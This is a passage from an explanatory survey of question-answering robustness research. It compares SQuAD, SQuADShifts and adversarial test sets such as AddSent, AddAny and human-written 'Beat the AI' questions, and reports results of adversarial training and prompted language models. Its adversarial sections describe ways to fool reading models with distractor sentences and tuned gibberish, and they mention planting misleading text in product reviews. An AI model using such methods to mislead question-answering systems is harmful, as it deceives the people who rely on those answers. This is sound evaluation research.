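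A model can score well on an out-of-distribution test while still relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut can work there too. RoBERTa-Large relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much when trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead of SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA is also the dataset whose scores best reflect reliance on shortcuts, and Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between a dataset's value for training and its value for testing. They suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly test whether a model can handle unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of text.

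SQuADShifts wasn't among the datasets they tested, and its passages look much more like SQuAD's. Their measurements still allow a rough estimate of how much of the Amazon loss a known shortcut could explain. BERT-Base's relative drop of 11.6 percent is about 10 points of exact match. Even if closeness to the question's words identified the right answer for every SQuAD question and for no Amazon question, BERT-Base would lose only those 10 points, compared with an average exact-match loss of 24.8 points on Amazon. Many of the models in that average are older than BERT and may depend more on matching words, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with scrambled questions suggest.

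This estimate has the same weakness as reweighting, because it assumes that a model uses the shortcut equally often on both kinds of text. A model that doesn't recognize the vocabulary of a saucepan review might rely on nearby words far more often than it does on Wikipedia. The measured drops could also overstate the reliance on shortcuts, since questions whose answers lie far from the matching words may be harder for any reader. Splitting the Amazon questions the same way, and having people answer both halves, would help separate the two effects.

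## Adversarially built question sets compared with natural ones

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut is to add a wrong answer that the shortcut would select. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this by adding a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, which lowered the F1 scores of sixteen models by an average of 39 points. Models with similar SQuAD scores lost about 21 points on Amazon reviews. SQuAD scores also predict a model's score on these altered passages less well than its score on natural text. Other researchers have paid people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model's low score is partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

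### One misleading sentence

In one SQuAD example, the passage mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." An ensemble of BiDAF models, which had correctly answered "John Elway", changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The new sentence resembles the question but is about a different number and game, so the correct answer stays the same.

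They call this method AddSent. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
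3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. Up to five sentences remain.

AddSent then tries every remaining sentence on the model and counts only the model's worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of them at random, so it needs no access to the model.

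The sentences AddSent adds are often absurd ("The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters"), but they rarely make a question ambiguous. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one sentence that a reader could take as a real answer, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The human score is based on the majority answer from three crowdworkers for each question.

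| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single model | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

When AddSent caused the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3 percent.

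### Taking the worst of five

AddSent lowers scores by adding a distractor and by counting only the worst of several attempts. The second would lower the score of any reader who sometimes makes mistakes. If a reader answers each version correctly with probability $p$, and the versions are independent, the probability of answering all $k$ correctly is $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and five versions, this is only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

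AddOneSent separates the two effects. Adding one random sentence lowers the models' scores by 28.8 points, and choosing the worst sentence lowers them by another 10.2. For the crowdworkers, the drops are 3.4 and 9.7 points. Choosing the worst sentence therefore lowers both groups' scores by about the same amount, but it accounts for three-quarters of the crowdworkers' total loss and only a quarter of the models'.

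The second loss has different causes for the workers and the models. A different group of workers answered each version, and Jia and Liang point out that one of five groups would probably make a mistake even if all five read the original passage. The models always give the same answer to the same text, so their extra loss must come from differences between the sentences.

The formula exaggerates the effect for real readers. If their 89.2 F1 is treated as a success rate, the formula predicts a score of 56 over five independent versions, but the workers actually scored 79.5. Their score was higher because some questions have fewer than five versions, and a question that is easy in one version is usually easy in the others. AddOneSent is still the better comparison both with people and with SQuADShifts, where a model gets each question only once.

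### How well SQuAD predicts the adversarial scores

Miller and colleagues ran their own testbed on both attacks. The table compares how closely the models follow a straight line on each set.

| Test set | $R^2$ for F1 | $R^2$ for F1, probit scale | $R^2$ for exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-Wiki | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NYT | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
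| AddOneSent | 0.79 | not given | 0.80 |
| AddSent | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Progress on SQuAD carries over to the adversarial sets. The F1 slope is 1.51 for AddSent and 1.48 for AddOneSent, so a model that scores one point higher on SQuAD tends to score about 1.5 points higher on either set. The AddSent slope is 0.99 on the probit scale, so strong and weak models lose about the same amount on that scale.

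But individual models lie much further from the line on the adversarial sets. The typical distance is about 3 F1 points on Amazon. If the spread of SQuAD scores is the same for all sets, the slopes and $R^2$ values imply about 5 points on AddOneSent and nearly 6 on AddSent.

The contrast is weaker for exact match, where AddOneSent's $R^2$ of 0.80 is barely below Reddit's 0.82. On the probit scale, even AddSent's exact-match $R^2$ is 0.81, about the same as NYT's 0.82. F1 is probably the fairer measure here, since XLNet's strange exact-match scores lower the $R^2$ on the natural sets. But the claim that natural shifts are far more predictable than adversarial ones depends quite heavily on using F1.

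Jia and Liang's own results show the same scatter among older models. Fifteen of their sixteen models are neural networks that score between 69 and 81 on the original questions. Within this narrow range, the original score explains only about a sixth of the variation in AddSent scores. The BiDAF ensemble scores 1.5 points higher than the single Mnemonic Reader on the original questions but 12.4 points lower on AddSent. Jia and Liang suspect that Mnemonic Reader's component for relating distant parts of a passage helps it find all the evidence for the right answer.

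Some of the scatter on AddSent arises because each model is tested on the distractor sentences that hurt it most. AddOneSent doesn't choose sentences this way, and its scatter is almost as large, so the distractors must cause most of it. This is probably because they test one skill, telling a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it, and two models with the same SQuAD score can differ greatly in one skill. Answering questions about Reddit posts takes many skills, and a model's strengths and weaknesses in these partly cancel out. The scatter is also consistent with the Gaussian model of the trend, which fails when someone chooses the change in the data with knowledge of the classifiers. Jia and Liang designed their sentences around a weakness that they expected models to share.

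Even with this scatter, one has to compare a high AddSent score with the trend before calling a model robust. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a version of BERT trained with small perturbations scored highest on both attacks, but attributes this largely to its higher ordinary score. A model called KAR lost the fewest points. KAR uses WordNet, also the source of AddSent's antonyms, so it may have had the knowledge needed to detect the altered words.

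### Questions written to beat a model

A person can also write the whole question to fool a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's procedure but let each worker see how a model answered. The worker read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the F1 between the model's answer and the worker's was above 40 percent, the model won and the worker tried again. This threshold let the model win with "New York City" when the worker had marked "New York".

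The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT-Large, and RoBERTa-Large, a later relative of BERT. Workers beat BiDAF in 59 percent of attempts, BERT in 47 percent and RoBERTa in 44 percent. They averaged 9 to 12 minutes on a set of up to five questions, compared with the four minutes recommended for a SQuAD paragraph.

The table gives F1 for people and for newly trained copies of the three models, averaged over ten training runs on SQuAD. All scores use a single reference answer per question, which makes them lower than usual.

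| | SQuAD | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT-Large | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | not given | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions that a stronger model gets wrong are only slightly harder for people. The human score falls by 4.8 points from the BiDAF set to the RoBERTa set, while BERT's falls by 31.6. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage also shrinks, from an average of 3.0 words in SQuAD to 2.0 in the RoBERTa set, and fewer answers are dates, names or numbers.

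Bartolo and colleagues first removed every question that none of three validators could answer as the writer had, which was 12 percent of the questions in the BiDAF set, 15 percent in the BERT set and 17 percent in the RoBERTa set. They then calculated the human scores from one randomly chosen validator per remaining question, so the filtering must have raised those scores.

One reason for so many bad questions is that a worker can also "beat" a model by highlighting a wrong answer. Suppose 3 percent of all questions have a faulty answer, which the model never matches, and the model gets 90 percent of the others right. It then fails on 12.7 of every 100 questions, and 24 percent of those failures are due to faulty answers. If the model gets 95 percent of the sound questions right, that share rises to 38 percent. Questions that beat a better model therefore need more careful checking.

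### Unfair to the model in the loop

A model scores about zero on a test set made of questions it got wrong, however good it is. Suppose models A and B each miss 20 of the same 100 questions, and 12 of those misses are shared. On a test set made of A's 20 misses, A scores 0 and B scores 40 percent, although they are equally accurate on the full 100. A third model that misses 30 of the 100 questions, but only 6 of the 20 that A missed, scores 70 percent on this test set even though it is the least accurate of the three overall.

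Even a retrained copy of a model does better on questions selected because the original got them wrong. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a different random seed, exact match on the adversarial set built against that model rose from 0 to 11.6 for BiDAF, 18.9 for BERT and 16.1 for RoBERTa. The scores rose because the copies failed on somewhat different questions, not because they were better models.

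The model used to build an adversarial set can also determine which model scores higher on it. RoBERTa leads BERT by 7.6 points on the questions chosen because BERT got them wrong, and BERT leads RoBERTa by 2.2 on those chosen because RoBERTa did. Both leads shrink but remain after the two models train on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets. Neither ranking is a fair comparison of the two models. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models in the loop at once, which would make the set less dependent on any one of them.

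An extreme case is AddAny, another attack by Jia and Liang, which adds ten words of gibberish that a search has tuned to one model. It lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. The strings tuned to a single BiDAF model lowered its score to 4.8, but an ensemble of BiDAF models still scored 46.4 on them, and the two unrelated models scored near 60. AddSent's sentences transfer much better between models. Those chosen against the single BiDAF model lowered all four models to between 32.7 and 37.4, which suggests that the models share this weakness.

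The same problem doesn't arise with SQuADShifts, because no model's answers influenced which questions went into it.

### Does training on adversarial questions help?

Training on adversarial examples can raise a model's score on those examples without making it much more robust to similar ones. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on SQuAD together with unedited AddSent sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used a different list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary one. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names that AddSent used as fake answers, including Jeff Dean.

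Questions written by people are more varied, and their effect depends on the opponent. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT-Large on 10,000 questions at a time:

| Training questions | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.7 | 68.2 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.6 | 69.8 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 71.7 | 62.4 |

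Questions that beat a weak model are about as useful for training as ordinary ones, but those that beat a strong model are clearly worse. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set didn't lower BERT's SQuAD score, and raised its score on the RoBERTa set from 28.9 to as much as 47.8.

The most careful test of this is a randomized trial by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They assigned 741 question writers to fool BERT, to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions. All three groups worked on the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, and the adversarial groups earned a bonus of \$0.15 for each question that fooled the model. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind.

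The table averages the published F1 scores for RoBERTa-Large, using the data collected against BERT. The adversarial test sets are the three from *Beat the AI*. The other twelve are the datasets from a 2019 competition on generalization in question answering, including SQuAD, NewsQA and SearchQA. The "original data" are 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions.

| Training data | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other sets |
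|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Questions from workers trying to fool BERT | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Only the questions that did fool BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Original data alone | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Original data and ordinary questions | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Original data and workers' attempts to fool BERT | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Original data and questions that fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Training on adversarial questions improves scores on adversarial tests but mostly lowers them on other tests. RoBERTa does worse on the twelve other test sets when only the questions that fooled the model are added to the original training data than when nothing is added. The main exception is DROP, which was also built with a model in the loop. RoBERTa scores 51.2 on DROP after training on all the questions written to try to fool BERT, compared with 38.9 after training on ordinary questions. On average,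 training on the questions aimed at BERT instead of ordinary ones lowers RoBERTa's score by 1.9 points, or by 3.2 points if DROP is excluded.

One likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, and workers who noticed this moved on to other topics. In the development sets, 148 ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the questions that fooled BERT. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has fewer examples of questions about dates and people to learn from.

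The two studies largely agree. Kaushik and colleagues used questions written to beat strong models, and Bartolo and colleagues also found that such questions made poor training data. Neither team tested its models on SQuADShifts. The closest match to the NYT set is NewsQA, where RoBERTa scores 61.9 after training on ordinary questions, 56.1 after training on all the questions written to beat a model, and 50.7 after training on only those that succeeded. Questions written to beat a model seem unlikely to improve accuracy much on natural text from a new source.

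### Finding a weakness and predicting performance

The best argument for adversarial sets is that they can identify what causes a loss in performance. Nobody has explained most of the loss on Amazon reviews, where the vocabulary, style and topics all change together. AddOneSent adds a sentence to the passage and leaves the question and the original text unchanged, so the added sentence must cause the loss.

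The pattern of a model's failures on an adversarial set can show how it goes wrong. The BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent more often when the question repeated the passage's wording. The question shared a run of four words with the passage in 41.5 percent of the ensemble's successes, compared with 21.0 percent of its failures. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the false sentence with little resemblance to the question. Both findings suggest that the ensemble was matching words, which average scores on natural text could hardly show so clearly.

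But such a score doesn't predict how a model will do in use unless one also knows how often the difficulty occurs. Suppose a share $\pi$ of real passages contain a sentence as misleading as one of AddOneSent's. The expected score is

$$(1-\pi)\,s_{\text{ordinary}} + \pi\,s_{\text{distractor}}$$

With the sixteen models' averages of 75.4 and 46.6, and an invented $\pi$ of 5 percent, this comes to 74.0. A weakness that lowers the average by 28.8 points on the adversarial set would then lower it by 1.4 points in practice. Long legal contracts with many nearly identical clauses might have a much higher $\pi$. Nobody can estimate $\pi$ from the adversarial set, because its makers put a distractor wherever they could.

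When someone wants the model to fail, AddSent's worst-case score is a better guide to its performance than an average over ordinary text. For example, a seller who knows that a system answers shoppers' questions from product reviews could plant a misleading sentence in one, and would choose the most effective wording. Jia and Liang make a similar point about spam detection, where resistance to attack is a goal in itself.

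The Amazon set is a better guide than an adversarially built set to how well a model will answer questions about ordinary reviews, because its question writers were trying to ask good questions about real text.

### Adversarial tests of language models

AddSent is still used, for instance in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a university course project. But much of the newer work uses language models to write or select the questions, and two tests from 2025 have the same problems with worst-case scoring and selection.

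Cho and Watson (2025), in *MultiQ&A*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrite questions from 12 datasets in "radically different ways", then had separate copies of it answer each version. One of the datasets is SQuAD 2.0, limited to its answerable questions. Their worst-case score counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly, while their best-case score requires one correct answer. They conclude that the model stays fairly robust and consistent when its answers are combined by vote.

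The worst-case score has the same problem as AddSent, but more severely. The copies of the model ran with a setting that deliberately randomizes their output, so one might fail even if all were given the same question. With six versions of a question, as in the paper's examples, a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each would get all six right only 53 percent of the time if its errors were independent. Asking the original question six times would separate the effect of this randomness from the effect of the rewording.

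Some rewrites also change the question's meaning. One original question asks what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests, and one of its rewrites asks in what type of forest such organisms live. A model that answers both correctly gives two different answers, and the scoring marks one wrong. Jia and Liang paid people to remove sentences that contradicted the right answer, and automatic rewriting needs a similar check.

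Selecting questions that models get wrong also remains common. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of factual recall with questions that reflect what users ask about. The paper retained only questions that five open-weight models had all answered incorrectly, so that the test would stay difficult for future models. This follows the advice to use several opponents, but those five models would still score about zero if graded on the answers used for filtering, and closely related models may be at a disadvantage. GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Its accuracy would probably be much higher on the unfiltered set, which includes the questions that at least one of the five models answered correctly.

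## Which models leave the trend: training data, fine-tuning and prompting

Delphi, a model trained on six question answering datasets, scores higher on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews than any model trained only on SQuAD. Language models that answer from a prompt, with little or no training on SQuAD, also do better on average across 15 other datasets than their SQuAD scores predict. But most other models trained on several datasets gain little, and in 2022 the best prompted model's scores outside SQuAD only matched those of the best fine-tuned model. A brief search found no SQuADShifts scores for the leading language models of 2025 and 2026, though some may exist.

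### Training on six datasets

To see whether more varied training helps, Miller and colleagues added five models from the MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) 2019 shared task to their testbed. In this competition on generalization, teams trained models on six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested them on 12 others. The five models are the submissions that were publicly accessible and ran on CodaLab.

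The table compares their F1 scores with those of leaderboard models that score about the same on SQuAD. Part of BERT-Compound's Amazon result is illegible in the published table, but its rank puts it between 73.5 and 74.2.

| Model | Training data | SQuAD | NYT | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | six datasets | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
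| BERT-cased-whole-word | six datasets | 93.4 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | SQuAD | 93.3 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| BERT-Large+Adv. Train | six datasets | 88.6 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| MMIPN | SQuAD | 88.9 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| HierAtt | six datasets | 87.8 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | six datasets | 87.7 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 75.4 |
| BERT-Compound | SQuAD | 87.8 | 84.3 | 74.8 | about 74 |

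Delphi beats SpanBERT by 1.0 point on NYT, 2.6 on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon. On New-Wiki the two score almost the same, at 92.2 and 92.3. Delphi's advantage therefore appears only on text that differs from SQuAD's, as one would hope from more varied training. Delphi still scores about four points below the human readers on Reddit and Amazon.

Delphi's lead over the best SQuAD-only model, XLNet-123++, is less certain on Amazon than on Reddit. XLNet-123++, which was also trained on SQuAD's development set, scores 87.2 on Amazon, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. On Reddit it scores 84.8, well below Delphi's 88.0.

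Delphi's apparent robustness also depends on which trend line is used to predict its score. The straight line for Amazon predicts about 81 F1 for a model with Delphi's SQuAD score, which gives Delphi an effective robustness of nearly 7 points. But that line underpredicts the scores of most strong models. Extending the trend from BERT-Large on the probit scale gives a prediction of about 85 F1 and an effective robustness of 3 points, which agrees much better with the comparison to SpanBERT.

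HierAtt and BERT-Compound have the same F1 score on SQuAD, so they can be compared directly, without the trend line. HierAtt leads by 1.8 points on NYT, 2.6 on Reddit and roughly 2 on Amazon. On Amazon, HierAtt is about 4 points above the linear trend and BERT-Compound about 2, so at most about half of HierAtt's apparent robustness there could come from its additional training data. On exact match, HierAtt scores 59.7 on Amazon and BERT-Compound 59.9, although HierAtt also scores a point lower on SQuAD.

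The other pairs differ by even less on some test sets. BERT-cased-whole-word leads its neighbor by 1.8 points on Reddit but by only 0.4 on Amazon, and BERT-Large+Adv. Train leads MMIPN by 0.2 on Reddit. Miller and colleagues conclude that many of the models trained on more data are only slightly more robust, or no more robust at all.

More varied training data probably helps somewhat, since most of the differences are in the expected direction. But the models in each pair come from different teams, and any of their design or training choices could account for a difference of two points. Training one model twice, once on SQuAD and once on all six datasets, would isolate the effect of the data. Keeping the number of training questions equal would also help, because six datasets supply more questions as well as more kinds.

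### Which changes to a model matter?

Awadalla and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2022, with over 350 models and 16 datasets. The models range from 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They measured each model's F1 on SQuAD's development set and its average F1 on the other 15 datasets. They used the trend of the fully fine-tuned models as the baseline for effective robustness.

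Full fine-tuning here means continuing to train all the parameters of a pre-trained language model on SQuAD, together with a new layer that picks the start and end of the answer. This layer is called a span prediction head. The alternatives either train the model differently or leave its parameters unchanged:

| Method | What happens to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot fine-tuning | Trains with a span prediction head on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions | Close to the usual trend |
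| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | Train a small share of existing or added parameters and freeze the rest | About as robust as training all parameters |
| RXF, FreeLB | Fine-tune with methods meant to make the model robust | On the usual trend |
| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | Trains the model to write the answer as text, on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions | Above the trend |
| In-context learning | Shows the model one or four solved examples in its prompt, with no training | Well above the trend |
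| Zero-shot prompting | Shows only the passage and the question | Well above the trend |

Architecture made no notable difference among the models with a span prediction head. Awadalla and colleagues compared encoders such as BERT, which process the whole text at once, with decoders such as GPT-2, which process it from left to right, and with encoder-decoders, which combine the two. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because these models were pretrained on different text, but differences in that text would have had to offset any large effect of architecture to hide it.

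To test the effect of size, the team compared BERT models of different sizes with one another and did the same for GPT-2, keeping architecture and pre-training text fixed within each family. Larger models weren't consistently more robust. They usually score higher on SQuAD and therefore on other data, but their gain on other data is about what the trend predicts.

The failure of RXF and FreeLB is more surprising, since they were designed to make models robust. Both use forms of adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small disturbances to its input. But an Amazon review differs from a Wikipedia paragraph in vocabulary, style and subject, and there is no strong reason to expect resistance to small disturbances to help with those differences.

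Most of these results come from one training run per fine-tuned model, but the team also fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large six times with different random starting values and orders of the training data. The average effective robustness hardly changed, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the wide gap between prompted and fine-tuned models.

### More SQuAD training, less effective robustness

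The few-shot experiments test more directly whether training on SQuAD causes the difference. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models to write answers, using 16 SQuAD questions, then 32, and so on up to 1,024. They repeated each experiment three times with different random questions.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, two GPT-style models with more than a billion parameters, were the most robust few-shot models. As the number of training questions rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores improved and their effective robustness fell. A model trained on only a few SQuAD questions must rely mostly on what it learned in pre-training, and further examples seem to specialize it for SQuAD.

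A model's effective robustness can fall even as its scores on other datasets improve. Suppose its SQuAD score rises from 60 to 75 and its score on another dataset rises from 50 to 58. If the trend predicts 40 on that dataset for a SQuAD score of 60 and 55 for a score of 75, effective robustness falls from 10 points to 3. More training would harm someone using the model on product reviews only if its score on reviews fell.

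It also isn't clear why these two models stand out. They are larger than all the other few-shot models in the study, and they are decoders, so either property could matter. Awadalla and colleagues suggest testing a T5 model of similar size, which would help to separate the two explanations.

### Does the result hold when mainly the text changes?

The main result is an average over 15 datasets, only four of which are SQuADShifts sets. The other 11 also differ from SQuAD in how people wrote the questions or marked the answers. Prompted models could handle those differences well without being any better at answering questions about reviews. For example, an 8-point advantage on each of the other 11 datasets and none on SQuADShifts would still average 5.9 points.

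Awadalla and colleagues also plot every dataset separately, and report that most show roughly the same pattern as the average. They discuss three exceptions:

- On New-Wiki, all models lie very close to the diagonal, so their scores are nearly the same as on SQuAD. This leaves almost no room for one method to be more robust than another.
- On SearchQA, with its quiz questions and search results, prompted models have no extra robustness, apart from the large GPT-J and OPT-175B models.
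- On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, fine-tuned models improve quickly once they score above 70 on SQuAD.

NYT, Reddit and Amazon have their own plots, but the text doesn't discuss them separately or give their numerical results. Since these test sets aren't among the exceptions, prompted models presumably lie above the trend on them too. The average doesn't show how far above, which is the important question.

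Models with little exposure to SQuAD may have a smaller advantage on SQuADShifts than on most of the other datasets, because fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model how much of a sentence SQuAD's workers usually mark. Learning this may be useless or even harmful for trivia questions from another project, but it still helps on SQuADShifts, where the workers followed the same instructions. However, UnsupervisedQA V1, which probably learned without SQuAD's labeled questions, lost only 4.9 points on Reddit, so low exposure to SQuAD may also help when the text changes.

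To fit solved examples into the prompt for the in-context learning experiments, the team cut the test passages to 200 tokens and the passages in the examples to 100. A token is a word or part of a word, so 200 tokens is roughly 150 words. The cuts also complicate the results, because some SQuAD paragraphs are longer than that and a model can't select an answer that was cut.

This lowers the model's scores, but it can raise its effective robustness. Suppose cutting removes the answers to a share $t$ of the questions on both test sets, the model gets no credit for those questions, and the answers it loses are no easier or harder than the rest. Its SQuAD score then falls from $x$ to $(1-t)x$, and its new score falls from $y$ to $(1-t)y$. If the trend has slope $b$, effective robustness changes by

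$$t\,(bx-y)$$

which is positive whenever $y$ is less than $bx$. Take a model that would score 80 on SQuAD and 65 on Amazon, and suppose that 5 percent of the answers disappear. With the Amazon slope of 1.36, its effective robustness rises by 2.2 points although it has become worse on both sets. The same thing happens if a model spoils a fixed share of its answers by formatting them badly.

The example uses an invented share and the slope for the leaderboard models, so it shows only that cutting passages could explain some of the advantage. On datasets with very long passages, cutting might remove many more answers than on SQuAD and make a model look less robust than it is. Awadalla and colleagues don't report cutting passages for zero-shot prompting, and the zero-shot models also lie well above the trend, so the overall finding is unlikely to be an artifact of cutting.

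The best fine-tuned model beats the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but their average scores on the other 15 datasets are similar. So although prompted models had greater effective robustness, someone choosing a model for unfamiliar text in 2022 had little reason to prefer one on accuracy alone. Prompting was more attractive to people who had no questions to train on. The result also suggested that prompted models might overtake fine-tuned ones outside SQuAD if their general accuracy kept improving.

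### Sample efficiency and robustness

If exposure to SQuAD made models less robust, one might expect any method that needs fewer SQuAD questions to improve robustness. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea. A model is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same score on its original task with fewer training examples.

The team trained models on different amounts of SQuAD or NaturalQuestions data and interpolated between the results, so they could compare models at equal scores on the original dataset even if one had needed far more training questions to get there. Their out-of-distribution tests included all four SQuADShifts sets, TriviaQA and the medical dataset BioASQ. They chose the training settings separately for each amount of data, so a model trained on few examples didn't use settings meant for many.

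Among five sizes of BERT, ranging from two layers to 24, larger models needed fewer training questions, but at equal SQuAD scores they were on average no more robust. RoBERTa models pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens showed a similar pattern. Those with more pre-training needed fewer training questions but were on average no more robust in question answering, although more pre-training did help on some individual test sets, such as BioASQ.

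These results agree with Awadalla and colleagues' findings about model size and about few-shot training with a span prediction head. They also make it less likely that the number of SQuAD training questions affects robustness by itself. If it did, the more sample-efficient models should have been more robust, because they need fewer SQuAD questions to reach a given SQuAD score.

Some pre-training may help a lot and further pre-training much less, at least up to a billion tokens. That would make the findings consistent with the leaderboard, where BERT models often lost fewer points on Amazon than older models with similar SQuAD scores. Most of the older models had no comparable pre-training, while even the weakest RoBERTa in this experiment was pre-trained on 10 million tokens. Current language models are trained on far more than a billion tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens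 at their scale.

Liu and colleagues didn't test prompting on question answering because their prompting method for BERT doesn't suit that task. They tested it on two others: judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning with a prompt improved average robustness with few training examples, but the advantage disappeared at about 130 examples on the first task and about 1,000 on the second. Zero-shot prompting did no better than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning and sometimes did worse.

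This differs from the result for question answering, but the two studies use different baselines. Awadalla and colleagues compare zero-shot models with models that have a span prediction head. Liu and colleagues compare them with models fine-tuned using prompts, which are already more robust than usual when data are scarce. A zero-shot model could lie on the line for prompt-based fine-tuning and still be above the line for ordinary fine-tuning.

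In Liu and colleagues' results, larger models were more robust on average at judging whether texts were positive or negative. But they had lower effective robustness than small models when trained on single sentences and tested on whole film reviews. A high average over many datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on any particular one, such as Amazon reviews.

### Recent language models on SQuAD

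The scores from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. They cover models trained for this one task and early language models such as GPT-J and OPT-175B, so they don't show how far a current model's score falls when the passages come from Reddit instead of Wikipedia.

The closest recent evidence uses only Wikipedia. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested language models on 10,000 questions from the public validation set of SQuAD 2.0. About half have no answer in the passage, and for these the model should return an empty answer. The other 4,990 questions are the most like those in SQuAD 1.1, so the table also gives the exact match score on them alone, calculated from the published counts.

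| Model | EM, all questions | EM, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 85.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 86.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 71.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 56.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 93.8 |

Fine-tuning the small 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a single pass over 87,000 training questions raised its score on answerable questions by 29 points. It then scored well above both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and above the 89.4 that the three human readers averaged on SQuAD 1.1. Its high score more plausibly comes from learning which words SQuAD's workers tend to mark than from understanding Wikipedia better than the other two models.

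Fine-tuning could also have improved the model's reading comprehension, and exact match can't separate the two improvements. Sekharan and colleagues didn't test the same models on SQuADShifts before and after fine-tuning, which would have shown how much of the gain carries over to other text.

### Correct answers in the wrong words

Nearly all the models on the SQuAD leaderboard selected a span from the passage. A language model writes its answer and may rephrase the passage, even when the prompt asks for an exact copy. Every difference in wording counts as at least a partial error in the official scores.

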